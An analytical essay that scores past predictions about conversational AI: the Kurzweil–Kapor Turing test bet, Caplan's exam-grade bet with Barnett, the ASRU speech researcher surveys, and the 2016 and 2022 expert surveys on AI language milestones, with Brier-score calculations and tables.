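The ranking condition is probably the harder one. If a computer were so convincing that the judges could only rank the candidates at random, it would finish among the top two of the four half the time. Ties count in its favour, which raises its chance of meeting the condition to 9/16, or 56%. If each judge calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, a computer that meets the ranking condition also meets the first one, so this computer would fail a trial 44% of the time. To do better, a computer would have to seem more human than some of the people, as GPT-4.5 did in the short games.

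Each session has at least three trials, and the published rules don't specify how many the computer must win. In three independent trials, the perfect imitator would have a 92% chance of winning at least one, a 59% chance of winning at least two, and an 18% chance of winning all three. The committee's choice of how many wins to require could affect the result as much as another year of progress in AI.

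### Bodies, brains and books

Kapor argued that to pass the Turing test, a computer would have to communicate as well as a person on any subject, and that people draw on far more than stored knowledge to do so. He noted that people have bodies, emotions, consciousness and the ability to reflect on themselves, and that they learn most of what they know about living from experience rather than books. He also distrusted the comparison of the brain to a computer and cited the limits of expert systems as a sign of how little AI had achieved.

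Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, accepted much of this. He agreed that emotion was at least as basic as thought and that expert systems would never be enough. But he expected future machines to have real or virtual bodies, and to learn from dealing with people and from watching huge numbers of human interactions on the web. He found Kapor's point about books the most compelling. He added that a machine would have to invent a human past, which is harder to defend under questioning than a real one, so it would need greater than human intelligence to pass.

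Kurzweil thought computing power would make all this possible and the study of the brain would supply the design. In the 1993 column he described a machine that simulated 128 million neural connections a second, about 150 million times slower than the brain. Closing that gap by 2019 required about 27 doublings in 27 years. Moore's law, which he described in the same column as a doubling every 18 months, would provide only 18 doublings, or a 260,000-fold gain. His forecast therefore depended on several kinds of improvement multiplying together. By 2002 he was saying that the power of information technology doubled every year.

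Kurzweil relied on brain scanning for the design. According to AI Impacts, his 2005 book argued that scanner resolution and the amount of data from scanners were both doubling every year, and that working models of the brain would follow soon after the data. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, a 1999 review of his previous book, gave 2020 to 2025 as his date for scanning an entire human brain.

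He also believed that the rate of progress doubled every decade, so the next thirty years would bring as much change as 140 years at the 2002 rate. The figure comes from counting each decade at the rate reached by its end (20 + 40 + 80). If the rate rises smoothly, the total is only about 100 years. The assumption of doubling matters far more than this difference in arithmetic, and there is no agreed way to measure a "rate of progress".

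Both men overestimated what a machine would need to hold a short conversation. GPT-4.5 learned mostly from text. It had no body or childhood, and its design did not come from a brain scan. Kapor thought that learning from text would leave out most of human experience. But people have written a great deal about their experiences, and in Jones and Bergen's games, questions about human experience were among the least useful for spotting the machine.

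Kapor's argument is stronger for longer or more specialised conversations. When a language model was tested among rock climbers, the subject it had trouble with was fear. In the Finnish test, looking for a personal history helped judges somewhat. A two-hour conversation would leave plenty of time for such questions, and for a machine to contradict itself about its invented life.

### Can a date be right when the route was wrong?

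If a machine meets the bet's terms before 2030, Kurzweil wins, and his forecast of the date deserves a good score regardless of how the machine was developed. How it was developed does matter when we decide how far to trust his other dates.

Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, would take place remotely. This was false in 2019 but became true in 2020 because of a pandemic. He gets credit for foreseeing that the technology would be good enough, but a 1999 forecast that named 2020 would have got the timing right only by luck.

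Kurzweil was right about how conversational AI would develop, as well as when. He expected machines to recognise patterns instead of following rules, and to learn from human behaviour recorded on the web. He also thought cheaper computing would drive progress, and large language models do depend on enormous amounts of computing power.

The brain was where he went wrong. Nobody had scanned a whole human brain in the necessary detail by the end of 2025, and the developers of language models did not need such a scan. Nor did his comparison with the brain's speed correctly identify the hardware required. At about 800 billion operations for each word or part of a word, and five of these a second, Llama 3.1 needs roughly a five-thousandth of the speed Kurzweil attributed to the brain, if we count each neural connection as one operation. (Training the model took vastly more computing than running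 it.)

His success with the Turing test should therefore raise our confidence in forecasts based on the general growth of computing, but only modestly, because it is a single case. It should barely raise our confidence in forecasts that depend on copying the brain. The Monitor's review also reported that he expected people to be able to load their minds into computers by the 2030s, which depends on brain scans that are not yet available.

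### A bet on exam grades

Most bets on AI finish sooner than Kapor's, and one about exams soon began to go badly for a confident sceptic. In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, that AI would not earn top grades on Caplan's exams by January 2029. Barnett had also written the Metaculus question about Kurzweil and Kapor.

ChatGPT had just got a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm when Caplan (2023) wrote in *AI Bet!* that he took base rates very seriously and that at least 95% of new technologies deliver less than was promised. Under the terms of his bet with Barnett, Barnett chooses an AI, and Caplan gives it his six most recent midterms and grades its answers like a student's. The AI gets one attempt at each exam. Barnett wins $500 if it earns an A or A− on at least five of the six, and otherwise Caplan wins $500. Barnett paid his stake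 in advance. If he thinks an exam or its grading was unfair, he can appeal to another economist, who may replace that exam with an older one.

OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three months later. A reader gave it the same midterm, and it scored 73 out of 100, when 60 was enough for an A. *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* reports that this would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. Caplan first suspected that the training data included his blog post about the exam, but knowledgeable friends told him it did not. He admitted that base rates had failed him but did not concede, because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. A new exam later provided a better check on whether GPT-4 had simply seen the answers. It scored 74 out of 90, when 50 was enough for an A, according to Caplan's *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

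The bet was apparently still open in February 2025, because *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a prediction market page, listed a related market that gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning. Although the bet has no formal result yet, Caplan's own grading has largely answered the question behind it. His grading is credible because it went against his own interest.

### What did the bettors believe?

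An even bet reveals little about confidence. Caplan could expect to profit if he put Barnett's chance anywhere below 50%, so he would have taken the bet at 49% or at 1%. He was more informative when he described what he had expected before GPT-4: a C in 2023, a B in three years, and an equal mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each of the six exams has a 50% chance of an A, independently of the others, the chance of at least five As is

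(6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 7/64 ≈ 11%

On that reading, Caplan had put his own chance of winning at about 89%, and within three months he cut it to 10–15%. The 89% treats the exams as independent, but an AI that does well on one will tend to do well on the others, and allowing for that would bring the figure closer to even. If Barnett wins, the implied forecast of 11% for that outcome will have a Brier score of 0.79. Someone that sure of winning could have offered odds of up to eight to one, and we would have learned much more from the size of the odds than from his willingness to bet.

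Caplan also had an excellent record. Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, mentions 24 wins in a row. Someone betting on coin tosses would almost never manage that, but someone whose bets each had a 95% chance of success would do it 29% of the time. Luu attributes Caplan's perfect accuracy mostly to making conservative predictions and betting against other people's bad ones. One loss after 24 wins would fit a 95% success rate very well. Caplan's rule could therefore be well calibrated over many bets and still fail to identify the rare technology that lives up to its promises.

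Barnett had also expected too little of AI the year before his bet with Caplan. In 2022 he and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that AI would reach no more than one of several milestones by the start of 2026. The milestones included scoring above 80% on every part of a broad knowledge test and above 90% on a set of mathematics problems, according to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. One of the pair later admitted that their timelines had been too long and that they should have expected to lose based on past trends alone. By January 2023, Barnett was betting on faster progress than Caplan expected.

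We can infer little from the money about how confident Kapor and Kurzweil were. The stake goes to charity whoever wins, and both men got attention for their views. The long wait also distorts the odds. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Gwern compared the expected value of open bets on the Long Bets site with that of a stock market fund, and found the site dysfunctional as a prediction market. An investment that earns 5% a year grows to 3.7 times its size over 27 years, while the winner of an even bet only doubles the stake for his charity. Unless the foundation earned a similar return on the money, even a man who was certain of winning could have given his charity more by investing his stake and donating the proceeds in 2029.

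## Did speech researchers foresee machines that converse?

Speech researchers expected talking products much too early and may have expected humanlike conversation much too late. In 1997, a group of them gave a median date of 2007 for voice becoming the normal way to book a flight by phone, and 2050 for a machine that could pass as human in a phone call of more than ten minutes. By 2021, the median for both was 2030. The 1997 flight forecast was wrong, but the forecast about passing as human is unresolved because there seems to have been no controlled test of a voice-only call that long.

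### Five surveys, six years apart

These dates come from a survey of people attending the Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding (ASRU) workshop, run by the engineering society IEEE. Roger Moore, now at the University of Sheffield, first conducted the survey in 1997, and it has continued every six years since. *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) describes the original form, which listed twelve statements and instructed respondents to write the year in which each would become true, or an "X" for "never".

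Later surveys kept those twelve statements and added eighteen more. Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, combined the results of all five. For the original twelve statements, the overall figures were:

| Survey | Respondents | Median date | Years ahead | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 13 | 17% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 17 | 22% |
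| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 19 | 28% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 10 | 17% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 2% |

In the twelve years from 1997 to 2009, the median predicted date moved eighteen years later. Moore concluded in *Progress and prospects for speech technology* (2011) that the future seemed generally no nearer than before.

Unlike databases of published predictions, the surveys include people who think something will never happen, and "never" counts as later than any date in the medians. For one statement in 2003, the respondents who gave a year averaged 2033, but 47% answered "never", so the median for the whole group was 2100.

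The form did not ask for probabilities, however, so the surveys can reveal timing bias but not calibration.

The 1997 survey answers were surprisingly negative, even though that year had been an exciting one for the field. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, the first commercial program for dictating continuous speech, arrived in April, and a rival from IBM followed in June. After discussing how funding agencies might react, those present at the workshop agreed not to publish the results, and Moore released them only in 2005, together with the 2003 results. Several of the predicted dates still turned out to be too optimistic.

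### Ten minutes on the telephone

The statement closest to the imitation game is that a person can talk by telephone with an automatic chat-line system for more than ten minutes "without realising it isn't human". The table compares it with five others from the original list. Each entry gives the median date, with the share of "never" answers in brackets.

| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
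|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute phone conversation | 2050 (30%) | 2050 (34%) | 2050 (36%) | 2035 (5%) | 2030 (0%) |
| Speech recognition as accurate as the average human transcriber | 2020 (9%) | 2030 (19%) | 2035 (19%) | 2030 (4%) | 2030 (0%) |
| Booking flights by voice over the phone is the norm | 2007 (5%) | 2010 (14%) | 2022 (37%) | 2032 (41%) | 2030 (5%) |
| Most automated phone systems accept speech, beyond just digits | 2002 (3%) | 2008 (2%) | 2015 (2%) | 2018 (2%) | 2021 (0%) |
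| Voice recognition is commonly available at home | 2007 (4%) | 2011 (5%) | 2020 (10%) | 2022 (6%) | 2022 (0%) |
| More than half of new PCs have dictation | 2000 (0%) | 2010 (15%) | 2015 (6%) | 2016 (3%) | 2020 (0%) |

The median prediction for the ten-minute conversation did not change for twelve years, and about a third of respondents thought it would never happen. In 1997, one respondent expected it in 1998 and another in 4001.

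The steady prediction of 2050 may not have been a considered estimate either. In an earlier paper, also called *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, Moore and Marxer found a peak at 2050 in the answers to each of the first four surveys. Many respondents may have chosen that year to mean "a long way off".

Between 2009 and 2015, the "never" answers fell from about 46 of 127 people to about 3 of 61, far too big a drop to attribute to chance, and the median predicted date moved fifteen years earlier. Moore and Marxer suggest two causes, Apple's launch of its voice assistant Siri in 2011 and deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Speech recognition had improved quickly in those years. Moore's timeline in *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology* records that Microsoft got 18.5% of words wrong on a standard test of telephone speech in 2011, a third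 fewer than older methods. By 2015, Google and IBM were announcing error rates of 8% on conversational speech.

The earlier pessimism may have come partly from researchers' methods. In 2003, 47% of respondents thought most speech recognisers would never completely stop using n-grams, which predict a word from the few words before it. 41% thought most would never stop using hidden Markov models, the standard statistical method for matching sounds to words. A program that looks back only a few words soon loses track of a conversation, so anyone who expected n-grams to last had good reason to doubt the ten-minute call. The published tables do not show whether the same people held both views. By 2021, nobody answered "never" to either statement about methods.

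The mood at the 2003 workshop was also poor. According to Moore's timeline, one panel considered whether anything was fundamentally wrong with hidden Markov models, and another considered when speech companies would start hiring again.

The ten-minute conversation is an easier task than an imitation game, because a caller to a chat line is not looking for a machine. Whether it is now possible depends on how many callers the machine must fool, which is unclear from the statement. If one is enough, the video calls with AI avatars come close, since a very few participants said they had never noticed that they were talking to an AI. If the machine must fool a typical caller, those calls are evidence that the conversation is not yet possible.

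In May 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a system for making bookings by phone, which raised concerns about deceiving people. But a booking is a short call about one task, so Duplex did not settle whether machines could converse.

If a voice system clearly meets the statement in 2027, the median dates from the first three surveys will have been 23 years too late, the 2015 median eight years too late and the 2021 median three years too late. If no system does so until 2050, the medians from the first three surveys will have been right.

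### Why products took longer

In 2021, the median respondent still thought booking flights by voice was nine years away, so the 1997 forecast was already at least 14 years too early. Overestimating speech recognition does not fully explain the error, because respondents in 2015 said websites were easier to use for this task. Better recognition could not make voice booking the norm once customers preferred websites.

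In a 2009 customer survey by the technology company Dimension Data, summarised in Moore's timeline, 40% of respondents avoided speech systems whenever possible and 42% used the internet instead of the phone. Moore, Li and Liao (2016) surveyed the general public for a third *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* paper and found them more optimistic than the experts about speech technology. Most still preferred typing to talking, mainly because of accuracy, privacy and the need to be online.

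At the 1997 workshop, participants argued that businesses would adopt speech in automated phone systems to cut costs and might not give callers a choice. This was plausible, but adoption took longer than they expected. In a 2012 survey by the trade publication Call Centre Helper, only 18% of the contact centres that answered calls with an automated system combined it with speech recognition. The median predictions of 2002 and 2008 from the first two surveys were therefore both too early.

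Voice recognition at home also came later than predicted. Amazon announced its Echo speaker in November 2014 and put it on general sale the following June, seven or eight years later than the median answer given in 1997. Moore and Marxer treat home voice recognition as a reality by 2021, although the median answer that year was 2022.

The score for the dictation prediction can depend heavily on how the wording is read. The statement requires only that more than half of new PCs have dictation at purchase or shortly after, not that anyone use it. Microsoft included speech recognition in Windows Vista, launched in January 2007. Most new PCs ran Windows, so the statement probably came true within a year or two, and the 1997 median of 2000 was less than a decade too early. But respondents in 2009 still gave a median of 2015, and may have been thinking of dictation that worked well enough for people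 to use. At a demonstration six months before the launch, Vista's speech recognition turned "Dear Mom" into "Dear Aunt" and then garbled attempts to correct the mistake.

The 1997 group may have done rather well on transcription, which tests ability rather than adoption. Microsoft announced in August 2017 that its system had reached human accuracy, three years before the group's median date. Later groups gave later dates, and even the 2021 group's median was 2030. The statement does not specify what kind of speech the system must transcribe, and a crowded meeting is much harder than a clear telephone call.

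Researchers seem too optimistic about products and too pessimistic about abilities, partly because nobody can show before 2050 that a median forecast of 2050 was too early. The case for a real difference rests more on the reasons respondents gave. A product needs demand as well as working technology, and many respondents said that people might choose other technologies even if speech worked.

### Kurzweil's dates and the researchers' dates

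From 2003, the survey also included predictions from Ray Kurzweil's books, allowing a direct comparison. His dates were far earlier than the researchers' medians:

| Statement | Kurzweil | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating telephones let people without a common language talk | Early 2000s | 2030 | 2040 | 2035 | 2034 |
| An intelligent answering machine asks callers what they want and how urgent it is | Early 2000s | 2015 | 2020 | 2027 | 2030 |
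| Most routine business transactions are with a virtual personality | 2009 | 2043 | 2060 | 2040 | 2070 |
| Most text is created by speech recognition | 2009 | 2100 | Never | 2050 | 2050 |
| Most interaction with computers is by gesture and two-way speech | 2019 | 2053 | 2100 | 2045 | 2050 |

The first two of Kurzweil's dates appear in the chronology from his 1990 book, which Kurzweil Technologies reproduced online. The statement about translating telephones repeats the chronology almost word for word. Read literally, it came true, at least for a few languages, when Microsoft launched Skype Translator in December 2014. By that measure, Kurzweil's prediction was about ten years too early, the 2003 researchers' was about fifteen years too late, and the 2009 researchers' was about twenty-five years too late.

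But the researchers evidently did not read it literally. In 2015, when Skype Translator already existed, their median estimate was still twenty years away, although for the first time nobody answered "never". They probably had in mind a service that worked reliably in many languages. By that standard, the outcome is undecided. Samsung added live translation of ordinary phone calls to its Galaxy S24 phones in January 2024, so the technology no longer needs a special calling service. But we can't judge how well it works from its availability alone.

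In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would commonly use translating telephones for many pairs of languages. In his 2010 review, he graded this "essentially correct", though he acknowledged that no such product had been on sale in June 2009. One of his main examples, the Jibbigo app, appeared that October and translated only between Spanish and English. Japanese, Chinese and Iraqi versions followed in 2010. He had the direction right, but in 2009 the app covered one language pair rather than many and had only a few months to become common.

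The researchers' most accurate predictions in this group were about the answering machine. Google introduced Call Screen on its Pixel phones in October 2018. It answers a call, asks who is calling and why, and shows the reply to the phone's owner. If Call Screen counts, the median prediction from 2003 was three years too early and the one from 2009 two years too late, while Kurzweil was at least thirteen years too early. If the statement means that most telephones are answered this way, it remains undecided, and the 2021 median of 2030 suggests that respondents read it that way.

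Kurzweil's prediction about virtual personalities clearly failed. In a passage of his 1999 book quoted by the blog Rad Geek People's Daily, he compares buying something or making a reservation through an animated character to a video call with a person. This had not become the usual way to do business by 2009, and in 2021 the researchers' median estimate was still 49 years away. Companies have since made much more use of chatbots and AI agents, but the statement requires that most routine transactions work this way, so it is too early to judge the researchers' dates. Kurzweil's predictions about dictated text and about gesture and speech also missed their deadlines, based on the researchers' answers in 2021.

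Kurzweil and the researchers disagreed much less about some products. In 1997 the researchers expected voice to be the normal way to book a flight by phone by 2007, two years before Kurzweil's date for making reservations through a virtual personality. Both expected customers to want to talk to machines. They differed most over difficult conversation. In 1999 Kurzweil gave 2029 as the date for a machine passing the Turing test, while the researchers' median for the ten-minute phone call was 2050. By 2021 the researchers had moved to within a year of his date, though theirs was for speech and his was for text.

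Executives at technology companies also gave earlier dates than the researchers. In February 2008, Bill Gates said Microsoft expected people to do more internet searches by speech than by typing within five years, according to Moore's timeline. In 2015, the median ASRU respondent expected speech to replace typed web search in 2061, and 44% said it never would. That same year, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, Xuedong Huang, predicted that machines would translate speech as well as a human by 2020. The researchers' median date for matching a human interpreter was 2050, and in 2021 it moved up to 2036. Replacing typed search goes further than Gates's prediction, but the difference in wording alone can't explain a gap of nearly fifty years.

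### Small samples, round years and a misprint

The 2021 survey's optimistic result comes from only 21 people, so each person accounts for almost 5% of the answers. None of them said that the ten-minute call would never happen, but others at the workshop may have thought so. If 13% of those attending had believed this, a random sample of 21 would still have included none of them about one time in twenty.

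The sample was also not random. The workshop took place online because of the pandemic, and Moore and Marxer had trouble finding respondents despite high attendance. They interpret the high share of respondents who gave their names, 62%, as a sign that people answered carefully. It could also mean that the survey attracted people who were confident about the field and happy to say so. Even in 1997 and 2003, when the forms were on paper, fewer than half of attendees returned one.

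Different people answered each time, so a change in the median doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind. Differences in respondents' experience probably don't explain the trend, since optimism did not correlate with years in the field in the 2009 survey.

Respondents also favoured round years. For the original twelve statements, 52 of the medians across the five surveys are years rather than "never", and 36 of those end in 0 or 5, compared with about ten expected by chance. In the 2021 survey, five of the twelve medians were 2030, including those for the ten-minute call, booking flights and voice control in cars. Respondents may have judged these equally difficult, or they may have written 2030 to mean "in about ten years".

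Moore noticed that in each of the first two surveys, the most common answers were about ten years ahead. One respondent in 1997 mocked this pattern by answering "in 10 years" to every statement, adding that the answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for another 25.

Such jokes have little effect on a median but can greatly distort an average. In the 1997 survey, for example, the average answer for when automatic captions would be pervasive on television was 2031. Both of Moore and Marxer's papers give the median as 2010 but put it three years after the survey instead of thirteen, so one of the two figures is a misprint. The year is probably correct, because the average was much later still.

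One extreme answer made the 1997 average misleading. Moore reported that the average forecast for captioning had moved from thirty years away in 1997 to fifteen years away in 2003, which put it at 2018. But one of the about 75 people who gave a year in 1997 answered 3001. Without that answer, the 1997 average is also about 2018, and the apparent gain in optimism disappears. The median forecast moved slightly later, from 2010 to 2012.

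## How well did AI researchers predict language milestones?

In 2016, machine learning researchers did fairly well overall at estimating how soon AI would manage a range of narrow tasks. They expected too little progress in language and too much in games and robotics, but these errors cancelled out in their overall score. Researchers who answered the same questions in 2022 did much worse. They typically gave dates four to ten years away for tasks that ChatGPT could do within months of the survey.

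### The 2016 survey

The survey's organisers contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Grace and colleagues report that 352 replied in May and June 2016. The best-known question was about human-level AI, but the survey also covered 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems. Each researcher saw four of these tasks, chosen at random, so each task's median answer comes from far fewer than 352 people. Only 42 answered the question about translation, and 31 answered the one about telephone banking.

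The organisers also split the researchers at random into two halves. One half, the date group, said how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half, the probability group, gave the chance that each task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers of both groups. The date group gave these answers for the eight tasks that depend most directly on everyday language:

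| Task | Standard to meet | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer factual questions | Better than an expert with internet access | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Telephone banking | As well as human operators, without annoying customers more | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Translate | As well as a fluent bilingual who is unskilled at translation | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Write a school history essay | High grades, and passes plagiarism detectors | 2 | 7 | 15 |
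| Answer open-ended factual questions | Better than an expert with internet access | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | Good answers | 4 | 10 | 17.5 |
| Transcribe speech | As well as a typical person, despite noise and varied accents | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Read a text aloud | An expert listener can't tell it from a voice actor | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The researchers expected machines to handle a bank's phone calls four years before they could answer open-ended questions, such as the survey's example of why the lights dim when someone turns on the microwave, but machines learned to answer such questions first.

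None of the 32 tasks was the Turing test, but Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel had asked about it in 2009, in a small survey of people attending a conference on artificial general intelligence. Most respondents expected human-level AI within the coming decades, but they disagreed strongly about when machines would reach milestones such as passing the Turing test, and even about the order of the milestones. The database of published predictions showed that people who work on general AI tend to give earlier dates than other AI researchers, so these respondents probably did not represent the field.

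### Levermore's score

Levermore counted 10 tasks achieved by February 2023, against about 9 expected. Levermore also gave the date group a Brier score of 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 that always predicting 50% would score.

To calculate this score, he needed the probability the researchers had given each task. The survey was six and a half years old, and "feasible" allowed a lab up to a year to do the task, so he reasoned that anything feasible within five and a half years of the survey should have appeared in public by then. The researchers had given only three pairs of dates and probabilities per task, so he used the probability for the latest date within those five and a half years. Translation, for example, had a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at seven, so he counted it as 10%, although a straight line between those points gives 35%. He also used 10% for tasks whose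 10% date had not yet arrived.

The rounding, which Levermore thought was unfair to the researchers, made almost no difference to their score. With straight lines between the points, the score is 0.22 instead of 0.21. Rounding down hurts the forecasts of tasks that happened but helps the forecasts of tasks that did not, so the two effects nearly cancel. The straight lines also give an expected total of 9.2 tasks, which agrees with Levermore's estimate of about 9.

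He then checked whether different dates would have scored better. He found that the score would have been 0.27 if every date had been 1.5 times further away and 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times closer. Both figures look too high, because applying his stated rounding rule to his published table gives 0.24 for the later dates and 0.25 for the earlier ones. The researchers' own dates still score best, but by a smaller margin.

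A harder comparison is with someone who knew in advance that 10 of the 32 tasks would happen, but not which ones. They would give every task a 31% chance and also score 0.21. Nobody knew that in 2016, so the researchers deserve credit for judging the overall pace. They showed only modest skill at picking the tasks. Of the eight tasks they had given at least a 50% chance, four had happened, compared with six of the other 24.

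Levermore also randomly reassigned the researchers' forecasts to the wrong tasks, which gave a score of 0.31. He did this only once, and the result happened to be worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is 0.27. That average is still worse than the researchers' actual score of 0.21, so they did have some sense of which milestones would come first.

AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics, a pattern Levermore also noticed. On the straight-line reading, they expected AI to have done about two of the eight language tasks by then, and Levermore judged that it had done four. They expected it to have done about four of the ten tasks that involved playing games or controlling a robot, but it had done only one, winning at poker.

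### How much depends on the verdicts

Levermore (2023) reported a score of 0.19 in an earlier version of the same analysis, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. He then changed two verdicts, deciding that AI could not yet beat the best players at the video game StarCraft and that it could explain its moves in a game to a layperson. The total number of milestones met stayed at 10. The StarCraft change did not affect the score because the forecast was 50%, which gives a score of 0.25 either way. The whole difference between the two versions' scores therefore comes from the other verdict, for which the forecast was 10%.

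How the school essay task is graded matters just as much. Levermore judged that AI could not yet write an essay that would get high grades. The writer Scott Alexander, who graded the same survey in *Through a Glass Darkly*, judged that AI reached this milestone in 2023. If we use Alexander's judgment for this task, the researchers' score rises to 0.24. A person who gave every task a probability equal to the new base rate, 11 in 32, would do better, with a score of 0.23.

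Some disputes come from the wording. The survey described a system that writes a sorting program given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. Language models can write sorting programs, but they have seen many such programs in training. Whether they meet the condition depends on whether "given" includes training data.

Other disputes come from the word "feasible". The researchers' most confident miss was Angry Birds. They gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best human players within six years, but no system had done so by 2023. Perhaps no leading lab was trying, though, and a scorer can usually see only what labs have chosen to do. Levermore warned that his count was therefore probably too low.

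### Asking for a date or a probability

The two groups often gave different answers, even though researchers were assigned to them at random. The date group's median answers put the chance of machines handling telephone banking within ten years at 90%, while the probability group's put it at 40%. For the school essay, the date group put the chance at 50% after seven years, while the probability group put it at only 25% after ten.

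This is a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by the form of the question. People usually sound more pessimistic when asked how probable an event is by a given year than when asked for the year when it will reach a given probability. In the 2016 data, this held for about two-thirds of the 32 tasks. Four showed the opposite pattern, including transcription, which people asked for a probability gave a 65% chance within ten years and those asked for a year gave 50%.

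The effect is larger for broader questions. In the 2023 survey, respondents who gave dates put a 50% chance on AI being able, within 17 years, to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The answers of those who gave probabilities implied 34 years. A different change of wording had an even larger effect in 2016. The combined forecast was 2061 when the organisers asked about all tasks and 2138 when they asked about all occupations, although a machine that can do every task would seem able to do every job.

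Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which form is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. Their combined estimates for an even chance were later than the date group's for the tasks with the biggest disagreements:

| Task | Date group alone | Both groups combined |
|---|---|---|
| Answer factual questions | 5 years | 7.2 years |
| Telephone banking | 6 years | 8.2 years |
| Translate | 7 years | 8 years |
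| Write a school history essay | 7 years | 9.6 years |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 10 years | 9.8 years |

This makes the survey's most admired forecast somewhat less impressive. Alexander marvelled that in 2016 the researchers had predicted that AI would write good history essays in 2023, which he thought was exactly right. But 2023 was the date group's answer. The combined answer, which Grace and colleagues gave in their paper's summary, was 2026.

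### The language tasks ten years later

The probability group's ten-year forecasts came due in mid-2026, so we can now score them without rounding or interpolation. We made the verdicts below, and calculated the resulting scores, for this comparison. Where the date group has no answer at exactly ten years, we interpolate linearly between the two nearest answers.

| Task | Chance by 2026, probability group | Chance by 2026, date group | Feasible by mid-2026? |
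|---|---|---|---|
| Answer factual questions | 50% | 90% | Yes |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 40% | 50% | Yes |
| Write a school history essay | 25% | 65% | Yes |
| Transcribe speech | 65% | 50% | Yes |
| Translate | 50% | 65% | Probably |
| Telephone banking | 40% | 90% | Unsettled |
| Read a text aloud | 50% | 50% | Unsettled |
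| Number of tasks expected | 3.7 | 5.1 | 6 to 8 happened |

The three question-answering tasks are the easiest to judge, since Levermore and Alexander both counted them as achieved by early 2023. A strict reader could object to that date for the factual questions, because the survey required the machine to find its answers on the internet and ChatGPT could not search the web when it came out in November 2022. It gained that ability later, well before the 2026 deadline.

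The best evidence that AI has reached the essay milestone comes from a harder test, in which GPT-4 earned As on two of Bryan Caplan's university economics midterms in 2023. The remaining doubt is whether the essay would pass plagiarism detectors. In 2016 the term meant software that looks for copied passages, which newly written text gets past. Programs that try to recognise AI writing came later, and the verdict would be less certain if the essay had to pass those too.

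Levermore also counted transcription as achieved in 2023. The standard is the performance of a typical person, who makes many mistakes when listening to varied accents in a noisy place. One of Alexander's tables dates the achievement to 2022, but another marks it as not yet achieved. The speech researchers surveyed in 2021 gave a median date of 2030.

Neither Levermore nor Alexander thought in 2023 that AI could translate as well as a bilingual person with no skill in translation. That standard is modest, and it covers only most types of text in most popular languages. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the evidence that they now meet it is indirect. In the Finnish imitation game, judges could not reliably tell ChatGPT 5.2 from a person. A model that fluent in a small language is unlikely to translate worse than an amateur in widely spoken ones, though fluency doesn't guarantee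 accurate translation.

The term "feasible" is hardest to apply to telephone banking. To meet the standard, a machine must handle one-off requests without annoying callers more than a person would. It does not have to pass for human, so voice systems' poor results in imitation tests are not direct evidence that they fall short. Replies as slow as those of the AI avatars on video calls would annoy most callers, though a leading lab working closely with a bank might well fix the delay within a year. Outsiders can't confirm this, and a bank that has not yet replaced its staff may be held back by regulation, cost or old software rather than by the AI.

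The standard for reading aloud is demanding, because an expert listener must be unable to tell the recording from a voice actor's. Li, Gao and colleagues used speech software to generate scripted conversations, which sounded less human to listeners than real people did, but reading a prepared passage is easier than dialogue.

If neither of the unsettled tasks was feasible, the probability group scores 0.28 and the date group 0.26, both slightly worse than always answering 50%. If both tasks were feasible, the probability group scores 0.30 and the date group 0.16. Nearly all of the date group's improvement comes from telephone banking, which it had thought 90% likely. Only a few labs and banks can check whether telephone banking was feasible, so outsiders can't tell whether the date group's forecasts were good or mediocre.

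The probability group was too pessimistic whichever of these verdicts we accept. It expected fewer than four of the eight tasks to be achieved, and at least five were, even if we reject translation. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because even with perfectly calibrated forecasts and independent outcomes, six or more tasks would be achieved about one time in eleven. Large language models account for most of the outcomes, so the outcomes are correlated and a lopsided result is even more likely.

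### The same questions in 2022

Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up survey in 2019 but reworded many of the questions. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), much of their data isn't directly comparable with the other rounds because wording strongly affects the answers. The 2019 results therefore can't show how forecasts for the milestones changed.

The 2022 round kept almost every question the same. Between June and August of that year, 738 researchers replied, 17% of those contacted. Only about 6% had also taken part in 2016. Alexander set their median dates beside the earlier ones and beside his own verdicts from 2023:

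| Task | Median date in 2016 | Median date in 2022 | Achieved, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer factual questions | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Telephone banking | 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
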